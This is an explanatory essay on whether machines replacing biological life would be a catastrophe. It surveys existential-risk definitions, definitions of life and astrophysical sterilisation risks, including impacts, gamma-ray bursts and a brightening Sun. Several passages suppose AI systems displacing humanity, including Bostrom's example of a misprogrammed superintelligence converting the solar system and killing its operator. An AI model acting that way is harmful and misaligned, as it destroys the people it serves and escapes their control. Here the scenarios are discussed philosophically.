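# Whether replacing biological life with machine intelligence would be a catastrophe for life on Earth

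## What would end, and what counts as a catastrophe

Every organism that biologists have examined carries its hereditary information in DNA or RNA. An enormous asteroid or comet impact, the slow brightening of the Sun, or something that living things bring about could end this form of life on Earth. Some scientists and philosophers think machines could end it too. Artificial systems might one day build and repair themselves without human help, and they might then displace humanity, or all organisms, by violence, by neglect or with human consent.

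If no cell survived on Earth and machines occupied the land, two observers could agree on every physical fact and still disagree about whether life had suffered a catastrophe. The machines in this scenario have designs that go back to human engineers. They do mathematics, keep the records of human history and perhaps enjoy their existence. One observer might say that life has ended and that something it left behind is still running. The other might say that life has changed its material, much as it changed its form when the first animals appeared.

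Scholars in different fields tend to give different answers because they count different things as the loss. Philosophers of existential risk, who study dangers to humanity's whole future, mostly ask whether intelligent beings would keep their long-term prospects. Many environmental ethicists ask what would happen to ecosystems. Astrobiologists, who study life as something that happens to planets, ask what kind of event a machine takeover would be in a history where some forms of life have often replaced others.

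### Organisms, replicators and machines

Nucleic-acid life means all organisms that inherit through DNA or RNA, which currently includes every organism. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (2024) sorts today's living entities into cells and virus-like elements, and adds that copying genomes ultimately depends on cells that metabolise and divide. Nucleic-acid life would therefore end with the last cell. Viruses might persist for a while as inert particles, but nothing would copy them. A genome sequence in a computer archive is not an organism either, though a machine with the right equipment might build one from it, in which case the end would not have been permanent.

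A replicator is anything, biological or not, that causes copies of itself to be made, with variations that are copied in turn. *On biochemical constructors and synthetic cells* (2023) describes a thought experiment from the 1940s in which the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to reproduce. His machine has a constructor, a copier and an instruction tape. The constructor follows the tape to assemble loose parts from the surroundings into a second machine, and the copier duplicates the tape and puts the duplicate inside. The second machine can then do the same. If the copier makes errors, later machines inherit them, and the line can in principle evolve. Von Neumann also saw that the amount of work a machine must do to reproduce depends on the parts it starts with. Joining two finished halves of a robot takes almost no work, but building a robot from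 ore and sunlight requires an entire industry.

Postbiological intelligence runs on manufactured hardware and no longer needs living organisms to persist or reproduce. Today's AI systems meet only the hardware condition, since people still make the chips and run the power stations. The historian of science Steven Dick applies the term to whole civilisations elsewhere in the universe. A postbiological intelligence need not copy itself, because a single durable machine could persist by replacing its own worn parts. Machines that do copy themselves could be as mindless as bacteria.

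### Extinction and sterilisation

People who speak of the end of life on Earth may have in mind the end of humanity, the end of animals and plants, or the end of everything down to the microbes. Jebari and Sandberg (2022), in *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension*, draw the most important line. They use "extinction" for the dying out of a species or a larger branch of the family tree, and "sterilisation" for the permanent elimination of all life forms on a planet. Extinctions belong to the history of life and can even enrich it: mammals and birds diversified after the mass extinction that removed the dinosaurs. Sterilisation stops that history. It also benefits nobody elsewhere, Jebari and Sandberg add, because biospheres are causally isolated from one another. (The biosphere is the sum of all ecosystems on Earth.)

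Human extinction would fall far short of sterilising the Earth. Jebari and Sandberg judge that neither the most apocalyptic nuclear winters in the literature nor the most pessimistic climate scenario of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would be enough to destroy the biosphere. The end of complex life is an intermediate case, in which animals and plants vanish but single-celled organisms survive. This stage could last a very long time. Jebari and Sandberg cite a model by Franck and colleagues of Earth under a brightening Sun, in which multicellular life ends 0.8 to 1.2 billion years from now, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) after 1.3 to 1.5 billion, and prokaryotes such as bacteria after 1.6 billion. On those figures, Earth would have only single-celled life for some 400 to 800 million years. Anyone who cares about forests and whales would have lost nearly everything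 at the start of that period, even though nucleic-acid life would survive.

An essay in Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal human extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, from final human extinction, in which the species also leaves no successors. It criticizes some futurists for using "human extinction" to mean something other than the disappearance of the species, which is what most people take it to mean. Replacement by machines would be terminal but not final if the machines count as successors, and much of the dispute is about whether they do.

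### Where the cause lies

A disaster is internal if living things or their products cause it, and external if something else does, such as an asteroid impact or a change in the Sun.

A machine takeover counts as internal only because of the words "or in what they make". If the boundary included only organisms, a hostile machine would be part of the lifeless surroundings, like an asteroid. Older disasters support the wider boundary. Jebari and Sandberg count the Great Oxygenation Event, in which oxygen built up in the air, as the first known mass extinction, because very few species had evolved any tolerance for such a reactive gas. Oxygen is not alive, but microbes released it, and a good account of the disaster has to include them. Computers and robots are also products of organisms.

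One objection is that machines, unlike a waste gas, could make plans. If they had designed their own successors for a thousand generations, they would look more like independent actors than a by-product, and the further they moved from human design, the odder it would sound to describe their actions as something life did to itself. This objection has some force as a point about responsibility, but it is weaker as a point about causes, because the machines would still descend from something that life made.

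Some disasters have both external and internal causes. The brightening of the Sun is an external cause, but Jebari and Sandberg argue that an advanced civilisation could delay its effects by at least a billion years. If civilisation collapsed beforehand, the Sun would still sterilise the planet, but an internal failure would have removed the means of delaying this.

### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the study of such dangers its central term. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) grades risks by scope (personal, local or global), intensity (endurable or terminal) and probability. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classes threats to the planet's biodiversity as global but endurable, along with moderate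 global warming and economic recessions, because humanity could recover from them or cope with the results. He adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

In a revision he circulated in 2012 and published in 2013, Bostrom added that the extinction must be premature and that the potential at stake is potential for *desirable* development. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the new wording and his reason for not naming the species. He sees no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species matches what people have reason to value. If humans evolved or altered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with today's humans, he writes, that "need not be in any sense a catastrophe".

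In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's "longterm potential". He does not limit "humanity" to the human species, though the word sounds narrower than Bostrom's phrase. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he explains that he singles out humans because they are the only known beings who respond to moral reasons, and that if humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom *‘Humanity’* discusses, describes the reverse case, in which the human species survives but much of what people mean by "humanity" is lost.

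Bostrom and Ord set different criteria for a successor. Bostrom's wording requires intelligence and an origin on Earth. Ord's requires moral agency and descent from humanity, so it would exclude a clever machine that no moral argument could move. Neither mentions cells, carbon or DNA. Bostrom's examples also suggest that the word "life" in "Earth-originating intelligent life" does not imply a particular chemistry. He treats uploads, minds transferred from brains to computers, as a possible form of posthumanity, his term for a society of technologically enhanced beings that humans might become.

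A pandemic that killed every human and spared every other species would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even though it would barely affect microbes, insects and forests. Another intelligent species might evolve later, but Convergence Analysis quotes a 2009 remark by Bostrom that its fate would not strictly be part of the future of humanity. The end of every organism on Earth would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe if machines carried intelligence and its prospects forward. It could still be one, because a future without a biosphere might be so much poorer that the loss would drastically curtail potential. Ord explicitly includes the environment and other animals in what he means by value.

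Whether the replacement is a catastrophe therefore depends on what the machines do, and Bostrom's classification of existential disasters shows how hard that can be to judge. He divides them into bangs (intelligent life of Earthly origin goes extinct in a sudden disaster), crunches (humanity survives but can never reach posthumanity), shrieks (some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable) and whimpers (a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value). He lists a badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks. In the bang, it is given a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. In the shriek, it takes over and pursues its faulty goals. Read strictly, his definition of a bang excludes the first case, because the calculating device may well be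 intelligent and certainly originated on Earth. Bostrom comes close to admitting this in a footnote on a related case, where he allows that a superintelligence might itself count as a form of posthumanity, which would make the outcome a shriek. Whether a machine world is a shriek or a success then depends on what is desirable, and Bostrom concedes that nobody can identify shrieks without knowing that.

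In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) identifies two properties that make humans special among the species now on Earth: intelligence and an especially high degree of sentience (the capacity for well-being). If artificial intelligence with both properties replaced *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, that "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view". Her best definition of the extinction type of catastrophe is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, *sentient* life.

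The added adjective matters for machines that think but feel nothing, which would satisfy Bostrom's 2002 wording, at least on its face, but not Greaves's. Greaves qualifies this in a footnote: if non-sentient AI took over and humanity died out, the result might still not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. She ultimately cares about the welfare that the long future contains, whatever the beings who enjoy it are made of. Ecocentrists, who hold that ecosystems matter for their own sake, would reject that starting point.

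### Plateau, collapse, transition

Astrobiology offers a way to describe the same event without first deciding what is valuable. In *The Future and Fate of Living Systems*, Schulze-Makuch and Irwin (2018) propose that any group of organisms meets one of three fates.

A form of life may reach a plateau, changing little because its environment is stable. Cyanobacteria have barely changed in shape or ecology for over two billion years, and sharks have stayed relatively stable for 400 million. It may collapse into total or near-total extinction because conditions change faster than it can adapt or better-adapted rivals displace it. Placoderms, armoured fishes, dominated the early Devonian seas, but unarmoured competitors had displaced them by the end of the Devonian. Or it may transition to a form of life with dramatically new features, which then spreads into many forms, each facing the same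 possible fates. Examples of such transitions are photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell, which arose when one cell came to live inside another.

Schulze-Makuch and Irwin then ask whether any species with technology will inevitably turn into something else. They name three possible descendants: genetically engineered organic beings, wholly mechanical forms with artificial intelligence, and virtual entities with no material body. Humans might fuse with their machines, and Schulze-Makuch and Irwin see pacemakers and artificial limbs as the beginning of that process. If humans and machines instead evolve side by side without merging, they write, the possibility that mechanical beings replace organic ones "clearly looms". They leave open how quickly and how peacefully that would happen. Biologists might also have to adjust definitions of life that stress organic complexity and natural selection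 if our descendants are mechanical.

Replacement by machines partly resembles the earlier transitions in this scheme, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, earlier transitions added branches to the tree of life and left most of the older ones in place. Bacteria did not disappear when eukaryotes arose, and all the new forms kept nucleic acids. A takeover that ended every organism would have no precedent among Schulze-Makuch and Irwin's examples. Second, the scheme applies to each group of organisms separately. If machines descend from anything living, they descend from humans, or more exactly from human work. Oaks, krill and soil bacteria would have no descendants among them, so for those groups the event would be a collapse like that of the placoderms, even if it counted as a transition for humanity.

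### What counts as life

Whether the machines would themselves be alive depends on the definition of life, and there is no agreed one. *Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature* (2026) recounts that the biologist Edward Trifonov found 123 definitions, and an appendix to *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) lists 135, the earliest from 1855. Loose definitions can include things that aren't alive, such as a candle flame, which has a birth, a death and a constant need for matter and energy. *What Is life?* (2024) traces the comparison between flames and living things to Heraclitus. Most serious definitions therefore add requirements based on chemistry, Darwinian evolution or information.

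The best-known definition of life comes from scientists whom NASA brought together in 1994. They suggested that life is a "self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". In *Q&A* (2010), the chemist Steven Benner explains that a living thing is "self-sustaining" if no intelligent keeper has to supply its sustenance, though it may still need food. Today's AI systems fail that condition, and a postbiological intelligence would meet it. Read strictly, the condition would also exclude the last animals in a reserve run by machines, though the panel probably did not intend that. Even self-sustaining electronic machines would not be chemical systems, so by this definition an Earth populated only by them would be lifeless.

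Benner explains why the NASA definition requires life to be chemical. If space travellers met talking beings made of pure energy, he writes, scientists would immediately change the definition to include them. They haven't changed it because they don't believe such beings could exist. The chemical requirement is thus based on a theory about what is possible, and a thriving machine civilisation would count against that theory. The definition alone is not enough to show that machines could never continue life.

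Trifonov reduced the definitions he collected to a purely Darwinian one: "Life is self-reproduction with variations." Machines can meet this definition if they copy themselves and pass on their differences, but they might not do so, because engineers dislike random variation. Bostrom mentions that one could design microscopic self-copying robots so that almost any mutation would stop them working. Machines that checked every copy against a master plan could last for a billion years without ever counting as alive under Trifonov's definition.

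Darwinian definitions of life also have trouble with individuals. *The essence of life* (2016) objects to the NASA definition on the grounds that only a lineage, not a single system, undergoes Darwinian evolution. Critics cite the mule, which is alive but cannot breed. Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, defends the definition against them and treats life as a collective phenomenon. A mule comes from evolving populations of horses and donkeys, so a single planet-wide machine with no parents, siblings or offspring would have a weaker claim to being alive. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020) reports a suggestion by some biologists that a living thing must also have an evolutionary history of its own. That would rule out anything built from scratch, even if it evolved afterwards.

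Informational definitions of life are the ones that most readily include machines. *The Multiple Paths to Multiple Life* (2021) starts from computer scientists' discovery that very different machines can carry out the same computations by simulating one another. It argues that, to the extent that the principles of life are logical, different hardware might support life's functions too. Researchers in artificial life have long held similar views. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (2005) discusses a well-known list of eight criteria, which includes the statement that life is a pattern in spacetime. On such a view, replacing cells with circuits could change only what carries the pattern. But it is easy to overlook which pattern would continue. Machines that grew out of human culture would carry forward languages, theorems and engineering, but they would not carry forward the pattern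 that makes a beetle unless somebody had kept it running. Storing a description of a beetle would not be enough, because the description does not do what a beetle does.

There is also a case for not inferring life from intelligence. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes De Collibus's 2023 argument about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The argument's core claim is that living systems evolved intelligence as a tool for staying alive, so fluent language is no evidence of life. People can switch a language model off and restart it without its having died. The argument concerns systems that depend on human operators, and it would apply less strongly to machines that had to secure their own energy and repairs. It does show that there could be a great deal of thought on a planet that, by a reasonable definition, had no life.

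Whether the machines count as alive matters less than the length of the debate suggests. However biologists classified them, whales would still be extinct and the machines might still be happy.

### Four questions

It helps to break the opening puzzle into questions that can have different answers in the same case.

1. Does all nucleic-acid life end? Biology can answer this, and a surviving colony of bacteria deep in the rock is enough to make the answer no.
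2. Where does the cause lie? It may lie outside life and its products, or in organisms and the things they make.
3. Does anything that life produced carry on? When life's place, or humanity's, passes to something that life or humanity produced, the event is a succession. Successions differ in what they hand down, which may be genes, minds, knowledge or only machinery.
4. What of value is lost beyond recovery? The answer depends partly on ethics: for Greaves on the welfare of future beings, for an ecocentrist on the fate of ecosystems. It also depends on what a successor could restore. Machines might rebuild a forest from stored genomes, but the philosopher Holmes Rolston, whose view Jebari and Sandberg report, ties part of the value of ecosystems to their particular evolutionary history, and a rebuilt forest would not continue that history.

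## Disasters from outside: impacts, exploding stars and the brightening Sun

About 66 million years ago an asteroid some 10 kilometres across struck what is now Mexico, and between 60 and 80 per cent of animal species died out, according to Drabon, Knoll and colleagues (2024) in *Effect of a giant meteorite impact on Paleoarchean surface environments and life*. The impact came nowhere near sterilising the Earth. Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, note that around 90 per cent of bony fish species survived and that the impact had little effect on the deep ocean. To sterilise the Earth, a disaster would also have to kill the organisms on the sea floor and in the rock beneath it.

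### Boiling the ocean

All known organisms need liquid water, so boiling the ocean would kill most of them. The ocean holds about 1.35 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, and warming one kilogram by 1 °C takes 4,184 joules. Warming the whole ocean by 1 °C therefore takes about 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules, and bringing it from freezing point to 100 °C takes about 5.6 × 10²⁶, roughly the energy of the sunlight the Earth intercepts in a century. If the asteroid of 66 million years ago had arrived at 20 kilometres per second and put all its energy into the ocean, it would have warmed the water by about a twentieth of a degree.

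Once water reaches 100 °C, turning each kilogram into steam takes a further 2.26 million joules, more than five times the energy that heated it. Heating and vaporising the whole ocean would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules.

A moving body carries energy equal to half its mass times the square of its speed. At 20 kilometres per second, that comes to 2 × 10⁸ joules for every kilogram. For a ball of rock with a density of 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre, the results are:

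| Effect on the ocean | Energy | Mass of impactor | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating to 100 °C | 5.6 × 10²⁶ J | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ kg | about 120 km |
| Complete vaporisation | 3.6 × 10²⁷ J | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ kg | about 225 km |

A real impactor would have to be bigger, because much of its energy would never reach the water. Citron and Stewart (2022), in *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth*, describe how a giant impact turns rock to vapour, which spreads around the planet as an atmosphere at 1,500 K (about 1,200 °C) or more. This atmosphere radiates heat up into space as well as down onto the sea.

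In the classic 1989 study of such impacts, *Annihilation of ecosystems by large asteroid impacts on the early Earth*, Sleep, Zahnle and colleagues concluded that some early impacts had evaporated large volumes of ocean and made conditions lethal across the globe. Citron and Stewart report that this study and a later one assumed that between a quarter and a half of the impact energy went into evaporating water, so an impactor would need a diameter of 350 to 440 kilometres to vaporise the whole ocean. The simple calculation agrees with this once it includes similar losses. For an impactor arriving at 15 kilometres per second, the required diameter rises from 225 to about 435 kilometres if only a quarter of its energy reaches the water.

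Citron and Stewart doubt that so much energy would reach the water. They estimate that vaporising the ocean would take an impactor more than 700 kilometres across. Under the table's assumptions, that size implies that only about 3 per cent of the energy would go into the water. They extrapolated their 700-kilometre figure from three-dimensional simulations of bodies 1,500 to 3,400 kilometres across.

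Few known asteroids are large enough. Vesta and Pallas, each a little over 500 kilometres across, exceed Sleep and colleagues' threshold but not Citron and Stewart's. Ceres, at about 940 kilometres, exceeds both. All three orbit between Mars and Jupiter, and none comes near the Earth.

### Refuges in the rock

Microbes might survive even an impact that turned the whole ocean to steam. Sleep and colleagues estimate that the surface would stay uninhabitable for thousands of years, but heat travels through rock so slowly that it penetrates only about 300 metres in 3,000 years, so microbes a kilometre down could live through it. Sleep and Zahnle (1998), in *Refugia from asteroid impacts on early Mars and the early Earth*, place any survivors in deep water or well below the surface, and they argue that only heat-loving microbes could have survived an impact that boiled the entire ocean. They also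 mention a possible refuge in rocks that impacts throw into space, some of which later fall back onto a habitable planet.

Citron and Stewart treat an impact as certain to kill all life on Earth only if it melts the entire surface and upper crust. In their simulations, this takes an impactor 2,000 to 2,700 kilometres across, about the size of Pluto.

Earth's early history provides some evidence about these refuges. Many scientists infer from lunar rocks that impacts surged about 3.9 billion years ago, in what they call the late heavy bombardment. Others think impacts declined after the planets formed, without a later surge. *The Role of Meteorite Impacts in the Origin of Life* describes an older hypothesis, "impact frustration", that heavy bombardment either kept life from starting before about 3.8 billion years ago or extinguished it, perhaps several times.

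Abramov and Mojzsis (2009), in *Microbial habitability of the Hadean Earth during the late heavy bombardment*, tested whether microbes could have survived the bombardment. They modelled 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms of asteroids, nearly the mass of Pallas, hitting Earth over 100 million years, with the same size distribution as today's asteroid belt. For each crater they calculated how much the rock heated up and how fast it cooled. They counted rock as sterilised above 110 °C, which they took as the limit for the most heat-tolerant microbes. The impacts sterilised at most about 37 per cent of the top four kilometres of crust, even assuming they all happened at once, and habitable conditions returned within 100,000 years. In the most extreme run, a hundred times as much mass hit a planet with a hotter surface and hotter rock, and some of the crust below the surface was still habitable.

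Mojzsis told the University of Colorado Boulder (2009) that the bombardment had "pruned" the tree of life rather than chopping it down. But his model doesn't test the worst impacts, because the largest body in its main version is about 300 kilometres across, too small to vaporise the ocean. Citron and Stewart think that much larger bodies hit the Earth after the Moon formed, possibly including one more than 2,500 kilometres across. *The Archean atmosphere* gives a median estimate of about 4.3 billion years ago for the last impact that vaporised the whole ocean. If life had already begun by then, nobody knows whether it survived underground or died out and started again.

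Geologists have better evidence for smaller impacts. In South Africa, Donald Lowe and Gary Byerly found beds of tiny spheres that had condensed from clouds of rock vapour. EARTH Magazine's *Ancient asteroids boiled Earth's oceans* reports their conclusion that around 3.2 to 3.3 billion years ago, two asteroids, each 50 to 100 kilometres across, boiled off enough water to lower the sea, possibly by 100 metres or more. The air stayed above 500 °C for weeks and above the boiling point of water for over a year, according to Science News' *Asteroids boiled young Earth’s oceans, remnant rocks suggest*.

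Drabon and colleagues studied rocks in the same region from just before and after another impact, 3.26 billion years ago. The impactor was 37 to 58 kilometres wide and had some 50 to 200 times the mass of the one that killed the dinosaurs. The darkness and heat probably harmed microbes that lived on sunlight in shallow water. But the impact also released phosphorus, an essential nutrient, and the tsunami brought iron-rich water up from the deep. Drabon and colleagues infer from the chemistry of the rocks that iron-feeding microbes then flourished for a time.

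Humanity would have no comparable refuge. An impact that vaporised the oceans today would end the species and leave no successor, unless people or self-sufficient machines had already settled beyond Earth. It would be an existential catastrophe by both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. It would probably also destroy every ecosystem at the surface and in the oceans, a loss that matters to ecocentrists, though nucleic-acid life could continue deep in the rock.

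### Exploding stars and the hardiest animals

Sloan and colleagues applied the ocean-boiling test to exploding stars as well as asteroids. They chose tardigrades as their test organism, reasoning that an event that would kill even tardigrades would kill everything. These eight-legged animals, no more than a millimetre long, can survive a few minutes at 150 °C, decades at −20 °C, and radiation doses of 5,000 gray or more. A dose below 5 gray kills half of the people exposed to it within a month, according to *Tolerance to Gamma Radiation in the Marine Heterotardigrade, Echiniscoides sigismundi*.

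They then ruled out extinction by less destructive events. An exploding star could strip away the ozone layer and expose the land to deadly radiation, but seawater would protect marine animals. Dust from an impact could block sunlight, but communities around volcanic vents on the sea floor don't depend directly on sunlight. If the atmosphere vanished, ocean water would form a new one.

Direct radiation is a weaker threat than heat because water absorbs gamma rays so strongly that their intensity falls exponentially with depth. A tardigrade can survive a dose of up to about 6,000 gray, or 6,000 joules per kilogram. That much energy would warm water by less than 1.5 °C, but a burst that could deliver a lethal dose through more than a few metres of water would carry enough energy to boil the ocean. Sloan and colleagues therefore took 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules, enough to heat the ocean by 100 °C, as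 their threshold.

An asteroid of about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kilograms could supply this energy if all of it went into the water. This mass is lower than the one in the table above because the paper assumes a faster impact, about 26 kilometres per second. The paper counts 19 known asteroids that are massive enough, along with a few dwarf planets.

A supernova, the explosion of a massive star, would have to be within 0.04 parsecs, or about an eighth of a light year. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is about thirty times as far away. Because the energy reaching a planet falls with the square of the distance, a supernova there would warm the ocean by only about 0.1 °C. Proxima is too small to explode, and the nearest candidate, IK Pegasi, is about 45 parsecs away.

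Gamma-ray bursts reach further because they concentrate their energy in narrow jets. Sloan and colleagues put the limit at about 13.8 parsecs, but the jet would also have to point at the Earth. They calculate the chance of such a hit at about 3 in 10 billion per billion years, and the chance that a passing star would disrupt the Earth's orbit at about 3 in 100 million over the same period. Even if the Earth drifted away from the Sun, life around its hydrothermal vents might continue for about a billion years.

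They put the overall probability of sterilisation at less than one in 10 million per billion years, but give an upper limit of around one in 100,000 for asteroids alone. These figures are inconsistent, since the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. The larger figure is the safer upper limit, and it is still very small.

Using tardigrades makes the calculation overstate the risk in some ways and understate it in others. Tardigrades are probably not the hardiest organisms on Earth. Some microbes live and reproduce at temperatures that tardigrades can only briefly endure, and microbes deep in the rock would survive even if the ocean above them boiled, so the calculation overstates the risk to life as a whole. On the other hand, *A computational structural study on the DNA-protecting role of the tardigrade-unique Dsup* explains that only dried-out tardigrades tolerate extreme heat and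 cold, and tardigrades in the ocean aren't dry. Their embryos are also much more sensitive to radiation than the adults. Any species that survived the disaster itself would need food, and animals would need oxygen, for generations afterwards.

Sloan and colleagues also acknowledge that a smaller disaster might evaporate part of the ocean, and that the water vapour might then trap enough heat to evaporate the rest. They estimate this could reduce the energy needed by about a factor of 100, but they expect such events to remain very rare.

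Plants and large animals are far easier to kill. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026) contrasts Sloan and colleagues' result with an earlier calculation that gamma-ray bursts are frequent enough to eradicate life even as far from the centre of the galaxy as the Earth is. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as life surviving. A burst that destroyed the ozone layer could devastate forests and human societies but leave microbes on the sea floor unaffected.

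No refuge would help if the planet, or space itself, were destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, consider a microscopic black hole that swallows the Earth, a "strangelet" that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form, and vacuum decay, in which space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light. Four billion years of survival do not show that such events are rare, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, however few those are. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore look at when the Earth formed. If catastrophes often destroyed regions of space, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that sterilising catastrophes from outside strike a given place less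 than once per billion years on average. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this argument contains a fundamental error. Some of the dangers they list, such as hostile robots from space, would more plausibly attack existing planets than wait for new ones to form, so the Earth's late formation is weak evidence of how common they are. This objection seems weaker against vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets. The survival of the other planets in the solar system is separate evidence that black holes and strangelets rarely destroy planets. Tegmark and Bostrom also calculate that a particle accelerator, an internal danger, has at most a one in a trillion chance per year of causing a disaster, though the *Comments* disputes that figure too. According to *Probing the Improbable* (2008), one large accelerator had run for five years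 on a safety report that overlooked the bias created by observers' survival.

### How a brighter Sun starves plants

The Sun will sterilise the Earth eventually if nobody intervenes. As it fuses hydrogen, its core becomes denser, which speeds up the fusion and makes the Sun brighter. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, use a standard formula for its future brightness relative to today:

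S/S₀ = 1 / (1 − 0.38 t/4.55)

Here t is the time from now in billions of years. The Sun will be about 9 per cent brighter in one billion years and 20 per cent brighter in two.

Heat alone would eventually kill plants, but they may run out of carbon dioxide first. Volcanoes release the gas into the air. Some of it dissolves in rain, which reacts with silicate rocks. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where organisms use them to build calcium carbonate shells. The shells settle on the sea floor, which slowly sinks into the Earth's mantle, where heat releases the carbon dioxide again.

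Rain reacts with rock in a process called weathering, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and speeds up in a warmer climate. When the Sun brightens, weathering therefore removes carbon dioxide faster than volcanoes replace it. The greenhouse effect weakens, and the surface cools until weathering slows to match the volcanic supply again. The cycle works like a thermostat with a response time of about half a million years. Each time it offsets a brighter Sun, it leaves less carbon dioxide in the air.

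In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model, keeping the Earth at today's average temperature would require carbon dioxide to fall from about 400 parts per million to 135 after half a billion years, 34 after 1 billion years, 6 after 1.5 billion and less than 0.5 after 2 billion. Most plants use C3 photosynthesis, for which older studies set the lower limit at 150 parts per million. C4 plants, which include maize and sugar cane, concentrate the gas inside their leaves, and their traditional lower limit is 10 parts per million.

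### How long plants have left

In 1982 Lovelock and Whitfield estimated that photosynthetic life had 100 million years left. They assumed that the whole biosphere would end when C3 plants could no longer survive. In 1992 Caldeira and Kasting used a better climate model and included C4 plants, which extended the estimate to 900 million years. They also calculated that the average temperature would pass 50 °C after 1.5 billion years, so by their account plants would run out of carbon dioxide long before they overheated. Most later estimates fell between 500 million and 1.3 billion years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the studies reused Caldeira and Kasting's climate model or closely related ones.

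Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, challenged a shared assumption about how strongly weathering responds to temperature. They write the rate of weathering, W, as

W/W₀ = exp((T − T₀)/Tₑ) × (p/p₀)^β

where T is the surface temperature, p is the amount of carbon dioxide in the soil, and the zeros mark reference values from before industry. Tₑ is the warming that multiplies the rate by about 2.7, so a larger Tₑ means a weaker response to temperature. The exponent β sets the response to carbon dioxide.

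If volcanoes supply carbon dioxide at a constant rate, weathering has to return to its old rate, so a fall in p must offset any speeding up from warmth. Caldeira and Kasting use 13.7 degrees for Tₑ and 0.25 for β. With those values, a planet that settles at 10 degrees warmer than before keeps only about 5 per cent of its old soil carbon dioxide. Graham and colleagues cite recent studies that put Tₑ at 30 to 40 degrees. With a Tₑ of 35 degrees and a β of 0.5, the same planet keeps about 56 per cent.

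Plants also speed up weathering, because their roots and decaying remains keep carbon dioxide in the soil at about ten times its level in the air. When plants grow poorly, weathering slows, which leaves more carbon dioxide for them. In Graham and colleagues' model, the decline in carbon dioxide can slow and even reverse for a while, and plants survive until the heat kills them 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now. This result depends heavily on the new weathering data. Across all the values the team tried, land plants last another 0.5 to 1.86 billion years.

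Graham and colleagues also calculate that C4 plants can survive on as little as 2.9 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and they raise the heat limit for plants from 50 to 65 °C. A desert shrub in Death Valley photosynthesises fastest at about 47 °C, and one grass that grows on hot ground can stay healthy for weeks with its roots at 65 °C for ten hours a day. The grass can do this only when it hosts a fungus that carries a particular virus, so 65 °C is a generous limit for plants in general.

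Haqq-Misra and Wolf then used a three-dimensional climate model, which can represent clouds, winds and differences between regions. It predicted less warming from a brighter Sun than most simpler models had. They asked when plants would reach various limits in two extreme cases. With strong weathering, carbon dioxide falls and the temperature stays at today's level, while with weak weathering, carbon dioxide stays at today's level and the temperature rises.

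| Weathering | Limit for plants | Time from now |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 parts per million of CO₂ | 1.35 billion years |
| Strong | 2.9 parts per million | 1.64 billion years |
| Strong | 1 part per million | 1.84 billion years |
| Weak | 50 °C | 1.68 billion years |
| Weak | 65 °C | 1.87 billion years |

The limit of 1 part per million is tentative. Haqq-Misra and Wolf base it on cacti and similar plants, which can recycle the carbon dioxide from their own respiration, and on water plants, which can use carbon dissolved in the water. They call for laboratory work on both kinds of plant. They ran 29 separate snapshots of the climate and did not simulate the carbon cycle, so the real Earth could follow a path between the two extremes. Still, some plants survive for about 1.8 billion years whether the limit is starvation or overheating.

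### Losing the oceans, and the last microbes

Plants may die out sooner if the Earth loses its oceans first, which could happen in two ways. In a moist greenhouse, the surface reaches about 77 °C and large amounts of water vapour rise high into the atmosphere. Sunlight splits the water molecules there, the hydrogen escapes into space, and the oceans slowly disappear. In a runaway greenhouse, warmth evaporates water, and the vapour traps more heat, which evaporates more water until the oceans are gone. Once the surface is dry, weathering stops, so carbon dioxide from volcanoes builds up and the Earth comes to resemble Venus.

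Climate models give different dates for this. With carbon dioxide at today's level, Haqq-Misra and Wolf expect a moist greenhouse in about 2.1 billion years, though it could come much later if weathering keeps drawing the gas down. An earlier version of their model put the runaway greenhouse about 2.19 billion years away, but a different three-dimensional model, from a team led by Leconte, put it only 1.1 billion years away. If Leconte's team is right, the runaway greenhouse will kill plants before starvation or ordinary warming does, and improved estimates of what cacti can endure won't change when plants die out.

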